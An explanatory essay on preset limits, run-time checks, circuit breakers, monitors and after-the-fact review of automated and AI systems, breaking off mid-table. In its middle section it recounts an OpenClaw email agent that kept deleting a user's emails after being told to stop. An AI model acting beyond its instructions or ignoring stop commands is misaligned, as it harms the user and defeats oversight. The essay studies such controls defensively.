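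Pilots had helped decide when that system should act. In a 1995 study, they flew towards the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The study led to a design rule that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would come too late. That left no time to consult a pilot, but the rule already drew on pilots' judgement.

### Four kinds of limit

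A limit can apply to a single action, to how fast something changes, to the total over a period, or to the conditions under which the system may act. The figures below are invented.

| Limit on | Software that pays suppliers | Battery that sells power |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | No payment above €50 | Output of at most 60 MW |
| The rate of change | Each hour's spending at most double the previous hour's | Output changes by at most 2 MW a minute |
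| The total over a period | At most €2,000 in any 24 hours | At most 200 MWh in any 24 hours |
| The conditions for acting | Only suppliers whom staff have approved | Only while the cells are below 45°C |

Limits on single actions are not enough on their own, because fast software can repeat a permitted action many times. If the software makes 1,000 payments a minute of €50 each, all within the limit, and a supervisor needs five minutes to stop it, it will have paid out €250,000. A daily limit of €2,000 would stop it after 40 payments, regardless of its speed or the supervisor's reaction time.

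A limit on the rate of change has a similar weakness because permitted changes can add up, as the small daily rent increases showed. If a limit allows spending to double every hour, a system that spends €100 in the first hour can spend more than €50,000 in the tenth.

The daily total also needs a careful definition. If it restarts at midnight, the software can spend €2,000 just before and another €2,000 just after. If the company runs 25 copies of the software, each with its own limit, they can again spend €50,000 in a day. If the check counts only completed payments, the software can exceed the limit by sending many payments before the first ones complete, so the check has to count each payment before it is sent.

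### When a check has to intervene

Payment software can stay within its limit by refusing the next payment, but a moving machine cannot stop instantly. A run-time check, a simpler program that tests each proposed action, therefore has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet broken a rule against hitting the wall but certainly will.

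The battery in the table has the same problem. Suppose it holds 100 MWh when full, its operator wants to keep 20 MWh for emergencies, and it is selling 60 MW. Its output can fall by only 2 MW a minute, so it needs 30 minutes to stop. At an average of 30 MW, it delivers another 15 MWh while stopping. A check triggered only when the charge reached 20 MWh would therefore leave 5 MWh in reserve.

In general, the battery can keep its reserve only if

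charge − 20 ≥ *P*² / (2*ρ*)

where *P* is the output in megawatts and *ρ* is the fastest permitted reduction, here 120 MW per hour. At 60 MW the charge must be at least 35 MWh. At 30 MW it need only be 23.75 MWh, because halving the output cuts the energy needed for stopping to a quarter. A car's braking distance depends on its speed in the same way.

The limit of 2 MW a minute protects the grid from sudden changes but makes the reserve harder to protect. Engineers could miss this if they set the two limits separately.

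Simplex, shields and control barrier functions, the three main designs for run-time checks, all require the check to intervene while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback can still do this.

### Simplex

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex design. A complex controller is designed for the best performance and need not be guaranteed safe. A simpler, trusted controller can keep the system safe, though it may perform worse. A decision module chooses between them.

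For the battery, the complex controller could be learned trading software, and the trusted one could reduce output to zero by 2 MW a minute. Every minute, the decision module calculates how much charge the trading software's proposal would leave. With 36 MWh left, another minute at 60 MW uses 1 MWh and leaves 35 MWh, which is just enough to reduce output to zero with 20 MWh remaining. With 35 MWh left, another minute would leave 1 MWh too little, so the module rejects the proposal and the trusted controller takes over. Half an hour later, the output is zero and the charge is 20 MWh.

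A real system would include a margin for measurement errors. It would also wait until the battery had recharged well above the threshold before returning control, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate every few minutes.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested such a design on a simulated local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The decision module had to keep the solar equipment's voltage within 3 percent of its target while a deliberately bad controller kept raising it. Across 100 runs, the module switched to the trusted controller an average of about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have broken the limit, which is too little time for a person to make the switch. The complex controller therefore stayed in charge for nearly as long as was safe.

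In separate runs with only the solar panels connected, a learned controller reached the target voltage in about 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the trusted one. The decision module never intervened in the runs comparing the two. The main attraction of Simplex is that the operator gets the better controller's performance almost all the time. But these were ten-second simulations, and a real grid can behave differently from the model used to design the check.

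The guarantee also depends on the check working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module or the trusted controller, the system loses that protection.

Engineers normally prove beforehand that the trusted fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks fly groups of F-16s and sometimes give unsafe commands, but the checks prevent collisions. Engineers can therefore use a more capable fallback controller, though they then rely more heavily on the checks.

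### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield suits software that chooses from a list of separate actions, and researchers developed it for reinforcement learning. To build one for the battery, engineers could divide the charge into steps of 0.1 MWh and the output into steps of 2 MW. They would then:

1. Mark every combination with less than 20 MWh of charge as lost.
2. Mark any combination from which raising, holding and lowering the output all lead to a lost one.
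3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

The software may take any action that leads to an unmarked combination. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) distinguishes two ways to enforce this limit. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the software chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) adds a guaranteed time after which the shield returns control.

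Shields treat the learned software as a black box, according to *Follow the STARs* (2025). The operator can therefore retrain the software without building a new shield, as long as the battery and the safety rule stay the same. The difficulty with shields is the number of combinations of charge and output, which rises from about 31,000 for one battery to nearly a billion for two batteries that share a limit.

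A control barrier function avoids this list by using a formula. For the battery, let *h* be the spare charge, meaning the charge left after subtracting both the reserve and the energy needed to stop:

*h* = charge − 20 − *P*² / (2*ρ*)

The check then requires that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

If *α* is 0.2 per minute, the spare charge may shrink by at most a fifth of its current value per minute, so the battery must approach the limit more slowly as it gets closer. At 60 MW the battery uses 1 MWh a minute, so it may hold that output if it has 5 MWh to spare. With 2.5 MWh to spare, it must cut its output by at least 1 MW a minute, and with nothing to spare, by the full 2 MW a minute.

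The check picks the permitted action closest to what the trading software proposed. The output therefore falls gradually, while Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out equipment or alarm passengers, but the smoother method generally needs more computing power.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. The software, which was not AI, acted much faster than Knight's staff could. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, described the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

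The software divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed a new version but missed one of eight servers. That server still had old code, which no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code, and it sent out millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

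These trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a reviewer or a size limit would probably have allowed each one. Knight limited each order's price to within 9.5 percent of the best market price. But this price limit did not cover these 212 orders, and it would not have stopped repeated orders at ordinary prices anyway.

The SEC found that Knight lacked two checks that would have covered more than a single order at a time. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the software with those entering it, a comparison that would have revealed that the firm was trading far more than customers had asked for. It also had no control that automatically blocked new orders when the whole firm's exposure reached a limit.

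Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing enforced it. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales. At the average rate, these positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. If Knight had stopped there and lost the same proportion of their value, it would have lost about $140,000. But enforcing such a low limit might have blocked legitimate trades, because the account held shares from several sources.

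Knight relied on people to watch its positions, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers.

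A rule against this already existed. The SEC adopted the market-access rule in 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject an order if:

- it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is excessive, alone or together with other orders over a short period
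- it appears to duplicate another order
- the broker has not met the legal requirements that apply before a trade

The rule therefore combines limits on single actions, totals and conditions. A report after the trade is not enough, because the SEC staff's guidance refers to "preventing the entry" of orders over the limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

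### Sorting AI agents' actions by reversibility and stakes

Money gives a broker a common unit for its limits. An AI agent may delete files, send messages and buy things on the same morning, so no single total covers everything it does. Recent proposals instead sort its actions by how much harm they could do and how easily somebody could undo them. Ghanem includes both among the criteria for assigning an action to one of five levels of autonomy. A simple version might look like this:

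| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Act: rename a file | Act, then have a person check soon: hold a large payment |
| Hard to undo | Act within a small total: send a routine email | Wait for a person: delete the only copy of a customer's records |

Other proposals concern how to enforce such rules. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose in *Agent-Native Applications* that developers write down what an agent may do and when it must pause for a person. Separate software would enforce these rules, so safety would not depend on the agent restraining itself. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe approval checkpoints in the software that turns a model's output into actions.

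Sorting is harder than the table suggests because the same command can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Deleting a file, for example, is easy to undo if there is a backup. If the agent does the sorting, one mistake can lead it both to choose the wrong action and to label it safe. Operators can reduce the problem by making more actions reversible, such as by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. This also gives people more time to notice mistakes.

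The evidence that sorting works is thin. Ghanem presents the main claims as hypotheses and explains how researchers could refute them. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype, which shows that software can enforce such rules but not how much harm they prevent. The closest test is Yan's experiment, in which standing rules blocked less overreach than reviewing every action did. But those rules depended on the type of action, not on whether anyone could undo it.

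In a better test, researchers would plant harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work. One group of users would review the actions that the sorting selected, and another would review the same number chosen at random. Researchers could then compare the amount of irreversible harm in the two groups.

Limits also become less reliable when agents from several organisations interact. Reid and colleagues warn that these interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls cover. Each agent could stay within its own limits and still contribute to collective harm, as with batteries that share forecasting software.

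### Objections to preset limits

People can only limit harms they have thought of. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the method's main downside is that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Such foresight can be narrow. After Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because one of its trading desks used test data by mistake, it tightened the controls on that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

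This objection applies less to limits on totals, because they restrict the damage without anyone having to predict its cause. A limit on Knight's exposure would have restricted its losses whether the cause was a missed server, a typing error or a hacker. But people still have to choose the right quantity to limit, since a limit on spending doesn't stop an agent from revealing a customer's medical records.

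Tight limits can also remove the benefit of using the system. If the battery's operator doubles the 15 MWh reserved for stopping, the charge it can sell at full power falls from 65 to 50 MWh. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) traces much of this excess caution to how engineers calculate which states are recoverable. Simple calculations often leave out safe states. Better calculations can restore some performance without adding risk.

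An overly cautious system can be dangerous as well as costly, because people may switch it off. One F-16 pilot said that pilots would probably switch the collision-avoidance system off after a single unnecessary recovery. The system's designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and let pilots choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. Where there is time, an operator can also let a person raise a limit for an unusual case. For example, the payment software could stop at €2,000 and ask an employee to make one decision about the rest of the day's spending instead of approving dozens of payments separately.

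Software can treat a person unjustly without breaking its limits, and better calculations or wider margins don't help that person. Suppose a ride-hailing company lets its software block at most 20 drivers a day for suspected fraud. If only 31 percent of flagged drivers are guilty, as in the earlier example, about 14 innocent drivers a day could lose their income while the software stays within its limit. The daily limit protects the company from a mass suspension, but it doesn't help those 14 drivers. A limit on conditions would help them more, such as a rule that the software may hold a disputed fare but may not block an account. Drivers would still need a way to challenge the decision afterwards.

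Finally, someone has to be accountable for the limits. The market-access rule requires a broker to keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify them every year. The broker chooses the thresholds, not the SEC. A law firm's note on Mondaq quotes SEC staff guidance that choosing a threshold requires the "exercise of reasonable business judgment".

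This division of work is sensible because a regulator can hardly know the right limit for every broker. But a signature is weak evidence that anyone has checked the limits. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he did not notice that this was different from stating that Knight complied. In its first review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

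A firm may also set its limits too high because it does not bear all the losses. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent, so some other investors got worse prices. Even a limit that Knight could afford to reach might have been too high to protect those investors. When an operator's mistakes can hurt outsiders, a regulator therefore has good reason to set a maximum itself or require the operator to justify its limit.

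## Stopping or slowing a system that is already acting

Preset limits cannot prevent harm from actions they allow. In those cases, a person or another program has to notice the problem and stop the system, which keeps acting until the stop takes effect.

### How many actions happen before a stop

As with any supervised system, the number of further actions depends on the rate of action and the supervisor's review time, which here has three parts:

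rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose software makes 10 payments a second and starts sending money to the wrong accounts. A supervisor takes 60 seconds to notice and 120 seconds to decide to stop it, and her command takes 5 seconds to work. In those 185 seconds the software makes 1,850 payments.

A faster stop button would prevent at most 50 of these payments. The company would gain more by letting the supervisor stop the software on suspicion and investigate afterwards. If that cut her decision time to 20 seconds, the total would fall to 850. Knight Capital's staff did the opposite in 2012. They tried to repair their trading software while it was still sending orders, which spread the fault.

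Slowing the software also helps. If it dropped to one payment a second as soon as the supervisor noticed a problem, it would make 600 payments before that moment and 125 afterwards, or 725 in total. She would have her full two minutes to decide, but the slowdown would delay most legitimate payments during that time.

The formula holds only if one command stops everything. If the company runs several copies of the software, or has already sent a batch of payments to its bank, more money will leave after the stop command. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a stop button or similar procedure but sets no maximum for any of these delays.

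### The email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, could not stop an AI agent that was deleting her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described a screenshot of her messages to the agent.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can continue. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and had not worked out whether she had missed something.

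At 6:00 pm a Meta AI director asked her OpenClaw agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on, "like I was defusing a bomb". *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) also recounts that the agent continued until she ended the process by hand. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

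Yue noticed the problem and decided to act within about a minute. The delay came from the last part of the formula, because her orders had no effect. Compaction explains how the agent lost the original instruction, but not why the later messages failed. According to 3DTested, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may not have triggered it, and a frightened user can hardly be expected to remember the exact wording.

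A stop command should therefore work without the model having to read and follow it. For example, a button on Yue's phone could have cut off the agent's access to her mailbox, whatever the agent was doing. Huang points out that OpenClaw did not treat the original instruction as durable. Separate software should have enforced that instruction too, because compaction could not then have removed the restriction.

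### Monitors that watch in a person's place

A monitor is a program that watches another system and raises an alarm or intervenes. Some monitors compare a measurement with a fixed threshold, some look for departures from the system's usual behaviour, and others use one language model to judge the actions of another.

A monitor can shorten both detection and decision. If it detects the faulty payments in a second but has to wait for the supervisor to decide, the software still makes 1,260 payments. If the monitor can stop the software without waiting for the supervisor, the number falls to 60.

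A Mondaq commentary argues that this kind of machine oversight is now necessary because people cannot follow the most complex agents fast enough to use a kill switch when they most need one. It reports encouraging results from models that judge other models but gives no error rates, which matter because harmful actions are usually rare.

Suppose a system takes a million actions a day and 100 of them are bad. A monitor catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the good ones:

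| | Actions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Good | 999,900 | About 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 5,090 |

About one in 57 alarms is real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 170 hours a day, the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing so many false alarms could also lead to the same fatigue as approving a coding agent's harmless commands.

A second monitor that checks only the flagged actions could reduce the load. If it confirms nine in ten of the bad ones and wrongly confirms one in 20 of the good ones, people receive 331 alarms a day, of which 81 are real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes.

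The monitor's response to an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. Stopping the whole system at every alarm would halt it every 17 seconds on average, while holding only the flagged action would let 99.5 percent of the good actions go ahead without delay.

Stopping the whole system makes more sense when many alarms arrive together. The monitor in the example normally raises three or four alarms a minute. If false alarms are unrelated, a rule that stops the system after more than 15 alarms in one minute would stop it by chance only about once in two years. If a fault suddenly made 5 percent of all actions bad, the rule would stop the system in about half a minute. The rule would not catch a single disastrous action, so the operator would still need to hold flagged actions individually.

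A simple count would have helped Yue too. A program could have paused her agent after 20 deletions in a minute without any information about which emails she wanted to keep.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Stock markets have used them the longest, and during the flash crash of 2010 automatic pauses both helped and did harm.

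*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the crash, by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its executive summary. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
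| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price fell by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price stabilised |
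| About 2:51 | The mutual fund's program finished selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares were back at normal prices |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. The program finished selling in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the fund had combined manual trading with more cautious programs and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

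The CME's pause lasted five seconds. It is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level and can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. By 2:45:28, orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning, and the pause gave new ones time to arrive.

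Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, so the pause did not work by giving people time to judge the situation. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally in share prices, though the company was praising its own safeguard. The timing supports that view, but one case cannot rule out that the price had simply fallen far enough to attract buyers. The market had also not fully recovered, because although the gap between buying and selling prices had quickly returned to normal, FIA, the futures industry's association, reported that there were still far fewer orders waiting than before.

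A second crisis occurred in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff then had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading but could handle only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

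Each firm had a sensible reason to pause, but customers' orders to sell kept arriving. Some orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. Exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those at 2:40 pm.

The CME had paused buyers and sellers together, while the firms' separate pauses removed much of the buying but let the selling continue. An operator designing a pause therefore has to consider both what the system was doing and what activity will continue without it.

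### Today's circuit breakers

American markets now stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close:

| Fall | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The main indices fell by roughly 9 or 10 percent on the day of the flash crash, so today's 7 percent rule would have stopped trading for 15 minutes. That is long enough for people to check their data and read the news. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reported that the rule stopped trading less than five minutes after the market opened on 9 March 2020. Market-wide halts are rare. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists one in 1997 and four in March 2020.

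Rules for halting trading in single shares came after the flash crash. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes, but only after its price had moved 10 percent within five minutes. Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes.

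For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price. If the average is $25, trades can take place only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest bid rises to $26.25, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw the orders at that price. If they do neither, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

Exchanges reached the 15-second stage 97,195 times in 2025 but paused trading only 10,763 times, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). In almost nine cases out of ten, the problem cleared without a pause. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, but its members represent the exchanges and FINRA. The report mostly compares the number of events with the previous year's, and a count of pauses cannot distinguish those that prevented bad trades from those that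 only interrupted good ones.

Overnight trading will have different rules. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca planned to begin it on 6 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands that generally run from 20 percent below the lower of two earlier prices to 20 percent above the higher. The two prices are the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 pm. If a share closed at $100 and last sold for $110, it could trade overnight between $80 and $132.

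If a share reaches a price band at night, trading will not pause automatically. An exchange may choose to halt trading in the share, but the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends. A five-minute pause at 3 am would do little good if no traders returned during it, and the SEC reasons that more buyers and sellers are likely to be present after the session.

### Delays that give people time to judge

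Operators can also build a delay into every action instead of waiting until something goes wrong. Some delays give a person time to decide, and others only remove the advantage of being fastest.

A batch auction is one way to slow trading. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Suppose two traders' programs react to the same news, one in 1 millisecond and the other in 5. When trading is continuous, the faster one gets the better price every time. In the auction, its 4-millisecond lead matters only if a batch closes between the two orders, which happens about 4 percent of the time. This gives firms less reason to compete on speed, but a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to review an order.

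A holding period can give people time to review a payment, if they are at work during it. Suppose a bank holds suspicious payments for 24 hours and its fraud team works from Monday to Friday. A payment held at 6 pm on Friday goes out at 6 pm on Saturday before anyone has looked at it. The bank could count the hold in working hours, or release the payment only after a review. It could also call the customer, since someone under pressure from a fraudster may reconsider after a conversation, and someone making a genuine payment can confirm that it is urgent.

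Even a long veto period fails if actions arrive faster than a person can review them. If a manager has an hour to object to each action, but 40 arrive every hour and each takes her three minutes to review, at least half will take effect without her review.

The length of a delay should also depend on the reason for it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the CME's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. Traders can replace missing orders within seconds but need minutes to judge what a war or a bank failure means for prices.

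### What a good fallback needs

Stopping a system leaves its work undone and sometimes leaves people in danger. Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while they waited for help, and a Cruise car injured a pedestrian further by pulling over instead of staying still. The simpler behaviour a system adopts when it stops or goes outside its limits is called a fallback, and the right fallback therefore depends on what the system was doing.

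| System | If it simply stops | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Ride matching | Nobody gets a driver | Send each rider the nearest free driver |
| Supplier payments | Some payments are half-finished | Finish or cancel those, and hold new ones |
| Battery selling power | The grid suddenly loses its output | Reduce the output gradually |
| Email agent | The inbox stays untidy | None needed |

The fallback must also work when the main system fails. If ride-matching software fails because its map data are wrong, a nearest-driver rule that uses the same map will send drivers to the wrong places too. Staff can handle only a limited number of cases, as the trading firms found when they went back to manual trading. An operator that plans to have people take over should work out in advance how many cases they can handle and which ones come first.

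The company also needs a plan for restarting the system. If the payment software stops for ten minutes, 6,000 payments accumulate at 10 a second. At its maximum rate of 20 a second, the software takes another ten minutes to catch up, because new payments keep arriving. During that time it runs at twice its normal rate, which might trigger the same monitor that stopped it. The company could let urgent payments through first and raise the monitor's threshold temporarily, but it should first confirm that somebody has fixed the fault.

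Operators rarely use a fallback, so they need to practise using it. The New York Stock Exchange requires certain member firms to take part in at least one industry-wide test of the market-wide circuit breaker each year, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026). A company with an AI agent could similarly plant a harmless fault and measure each part of the stop delay. If Yue had tried using her phone to stop her agent while it was sorting the test inbox, she might have found the problem before it did any harm.

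### When a pause is worth its cost

Stopping a system on an alarm is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > *C*

where *q* is the probability that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* is the cost of the stop. Suppose a stop costs $10,000 in lost service and would prevent $200,000 of harm if the alarm were real. The operator should then stop whenever *q* is above 5 percent. The single monitor described earlier would not justify a stop, because fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. With the second monitor, about 24 percent are real, and a stop would be well worth its cost.

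The harm from lost service depends on who has to wait. A ten-minute pause hardly matters to a supplier whose invoice is due next week, but it could strand a passenger late at night. Pauses also do less visible harm, such as keeping prices from responding to news while a market is closed. According to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that longer trading hours would avoid such distortions.

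False triggers may lead staff to switch the monitor off, as with the F-16's collision-avoidance system. An attacker who can provoke false alarms can also shut down the service without breaking into it. People who know the threshold may hurry to act before it is reached, as an investor might sell at a 6 percent fall for fear of being unable to sell at 7. An operator can limit these effects by slowing the system first and stopping it only if the problem continues, much as the single-share rule allows 15 seconds before a pause.

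When only one venue slows trading, activity can also move to others. During the crash of May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving sharply, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference had made the crash worse. The circuit breakers that the SEC approved that June applied to every American exchange, so sellers could not avoid a halt by sending their orders to a different exchange.

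Companies that run AI agents have no such arrangement, so each has a reason to set its threshold for pausing too high, since it could lose business to rivals that keep going. If the agents trade on one platform, its operator could pause them all at once, but no single operator can stop every agent on the open internet.

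## Checking, reversing and appealing actions afterwards

Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. When the supervisor in the payment example halts the software, 1,850 payments have already gone to the wrong accounts. The company still has to find the fault that misdirected them, get the money back, and answer the suppliers who say they were not paid. Each of these tasks can succeed while the others fail, though people often call all three "review".

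Suppose a ride-hailing company's software blocks a driver because her phone reported impossible jumps in location. Even after engineers correct the fault, she stays blocked until somebody restores her account. If an employee restores it without telling the engineers, the software may block another driver with the same model of phone the next day. The employee who hears her appeal may not have the power to restore her account or correct the fault.

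Checking actions, reversing them and hearing appeals also require different information. Engineers can look for the fault by examining a sample of blocked accounts, but the company needs a complete list of affected drivers to undo the damage. To hear an appeal fairly, it needs the driver's version of events, which the logs don't contain.

### What a log has to hold

For each action, a useful log holds:

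- the data the software used, as they stood at that moment
- the version of the software and its settings, including any values it had learned
- the options it considered and the one it chose
- when it acted and when the action took effect
- any limit or alarm the action triggered, and what people saw and did about it
- whom the action affected and what happened to them afterwards

Lyft's matching software updates its learned values after each match, so earlier values are easily lost. An engineer who reran last Tuesday's batch with today's values might get different matches. Saving the values would take little storage, about 14 gigabytes a day at 2,000 matches a minute and 5 kilobytes per match. Recording every rejected pair of rider and driver would take far more, so a company might do that only for a random sample of batches.

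The software should not be able to edit its own log, since an agent with permission to delete files could otherwise delete the evidence. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because it can be plausible without matching what caused the action.

Keeping a record of everything would be unlawful in some workplaces. The Platform Work Directive, which the European Union adopted in 2024 to protect people who work through apps, lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. But it forbids platforms to use automated systems to collect personal data on people who are neither working nor offering to work, so a platform could not use such a system to log where a driver went on her day off.

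### Finding faults by sampling

If a share *p* of actions is wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the probability that she finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows how many cases she needs for a 95 percent chance, and how long they take at three minutes each.

| Error rate | Cases needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |
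| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 |

The required sample size doesn't depend on the total number of actions, so software that makes 3,000 decisions a minute needs no larger a sample than slower software. One employee could review the sample in a month, while 1,000 people could not review every decision in real time. But her sample only allows her to estimate the error rate, and it will miss most of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the software makes 4,320 wrong decisions a day. If she finds and corrects one, the others stay wrong until engineers trace the cause and search the log for similar cases. If she finds no errors in 2,995 cases, the rate is probably below 0.1 percent, which could still mean thousands of errors a day.

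The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half, she needs about 5,990 cases. The assumption is more realistic for some kinds of work than others. Reid and colleagues point out that programming errors surface quickly, while in law a qualified practitioner has to assess the result.

Reviewers can avoid most of this work if they suspect where the errors are. Suppose all the errors fall on the 1 percent of drivers who use one old model of phone, and the software gets a tenth of their cases wrong. The overall error rate is 0.1 percent, so a random sample of all drivers needs 2,995 cases, while a sample of drivers with that phone needs only 29. Complaints are a good source of such suspicions but a poor basis for estimating the overall error rate, because the people who complain are not a random sample.

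### Planted errors and override rates

When testers plant errors, they know the total and can calculate what share was found. Ghanem describes the final round of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, in which programs found 54 of 63 synthetic flaws in software, or 86 percent. The programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, but nobody can calculate what share of the real flaws that was, because the total is unknown.

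An employer can test human reviewers by planting errors in copies of closed cases and mixing the copies into their work. A wrong answer on a copy harms nobody. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 99 percent.

The choice of cases also matters, because software and reviewers tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose cases come in two kinds:

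| | Share of cases | Software is wrong | Reviewer misses an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 10% |
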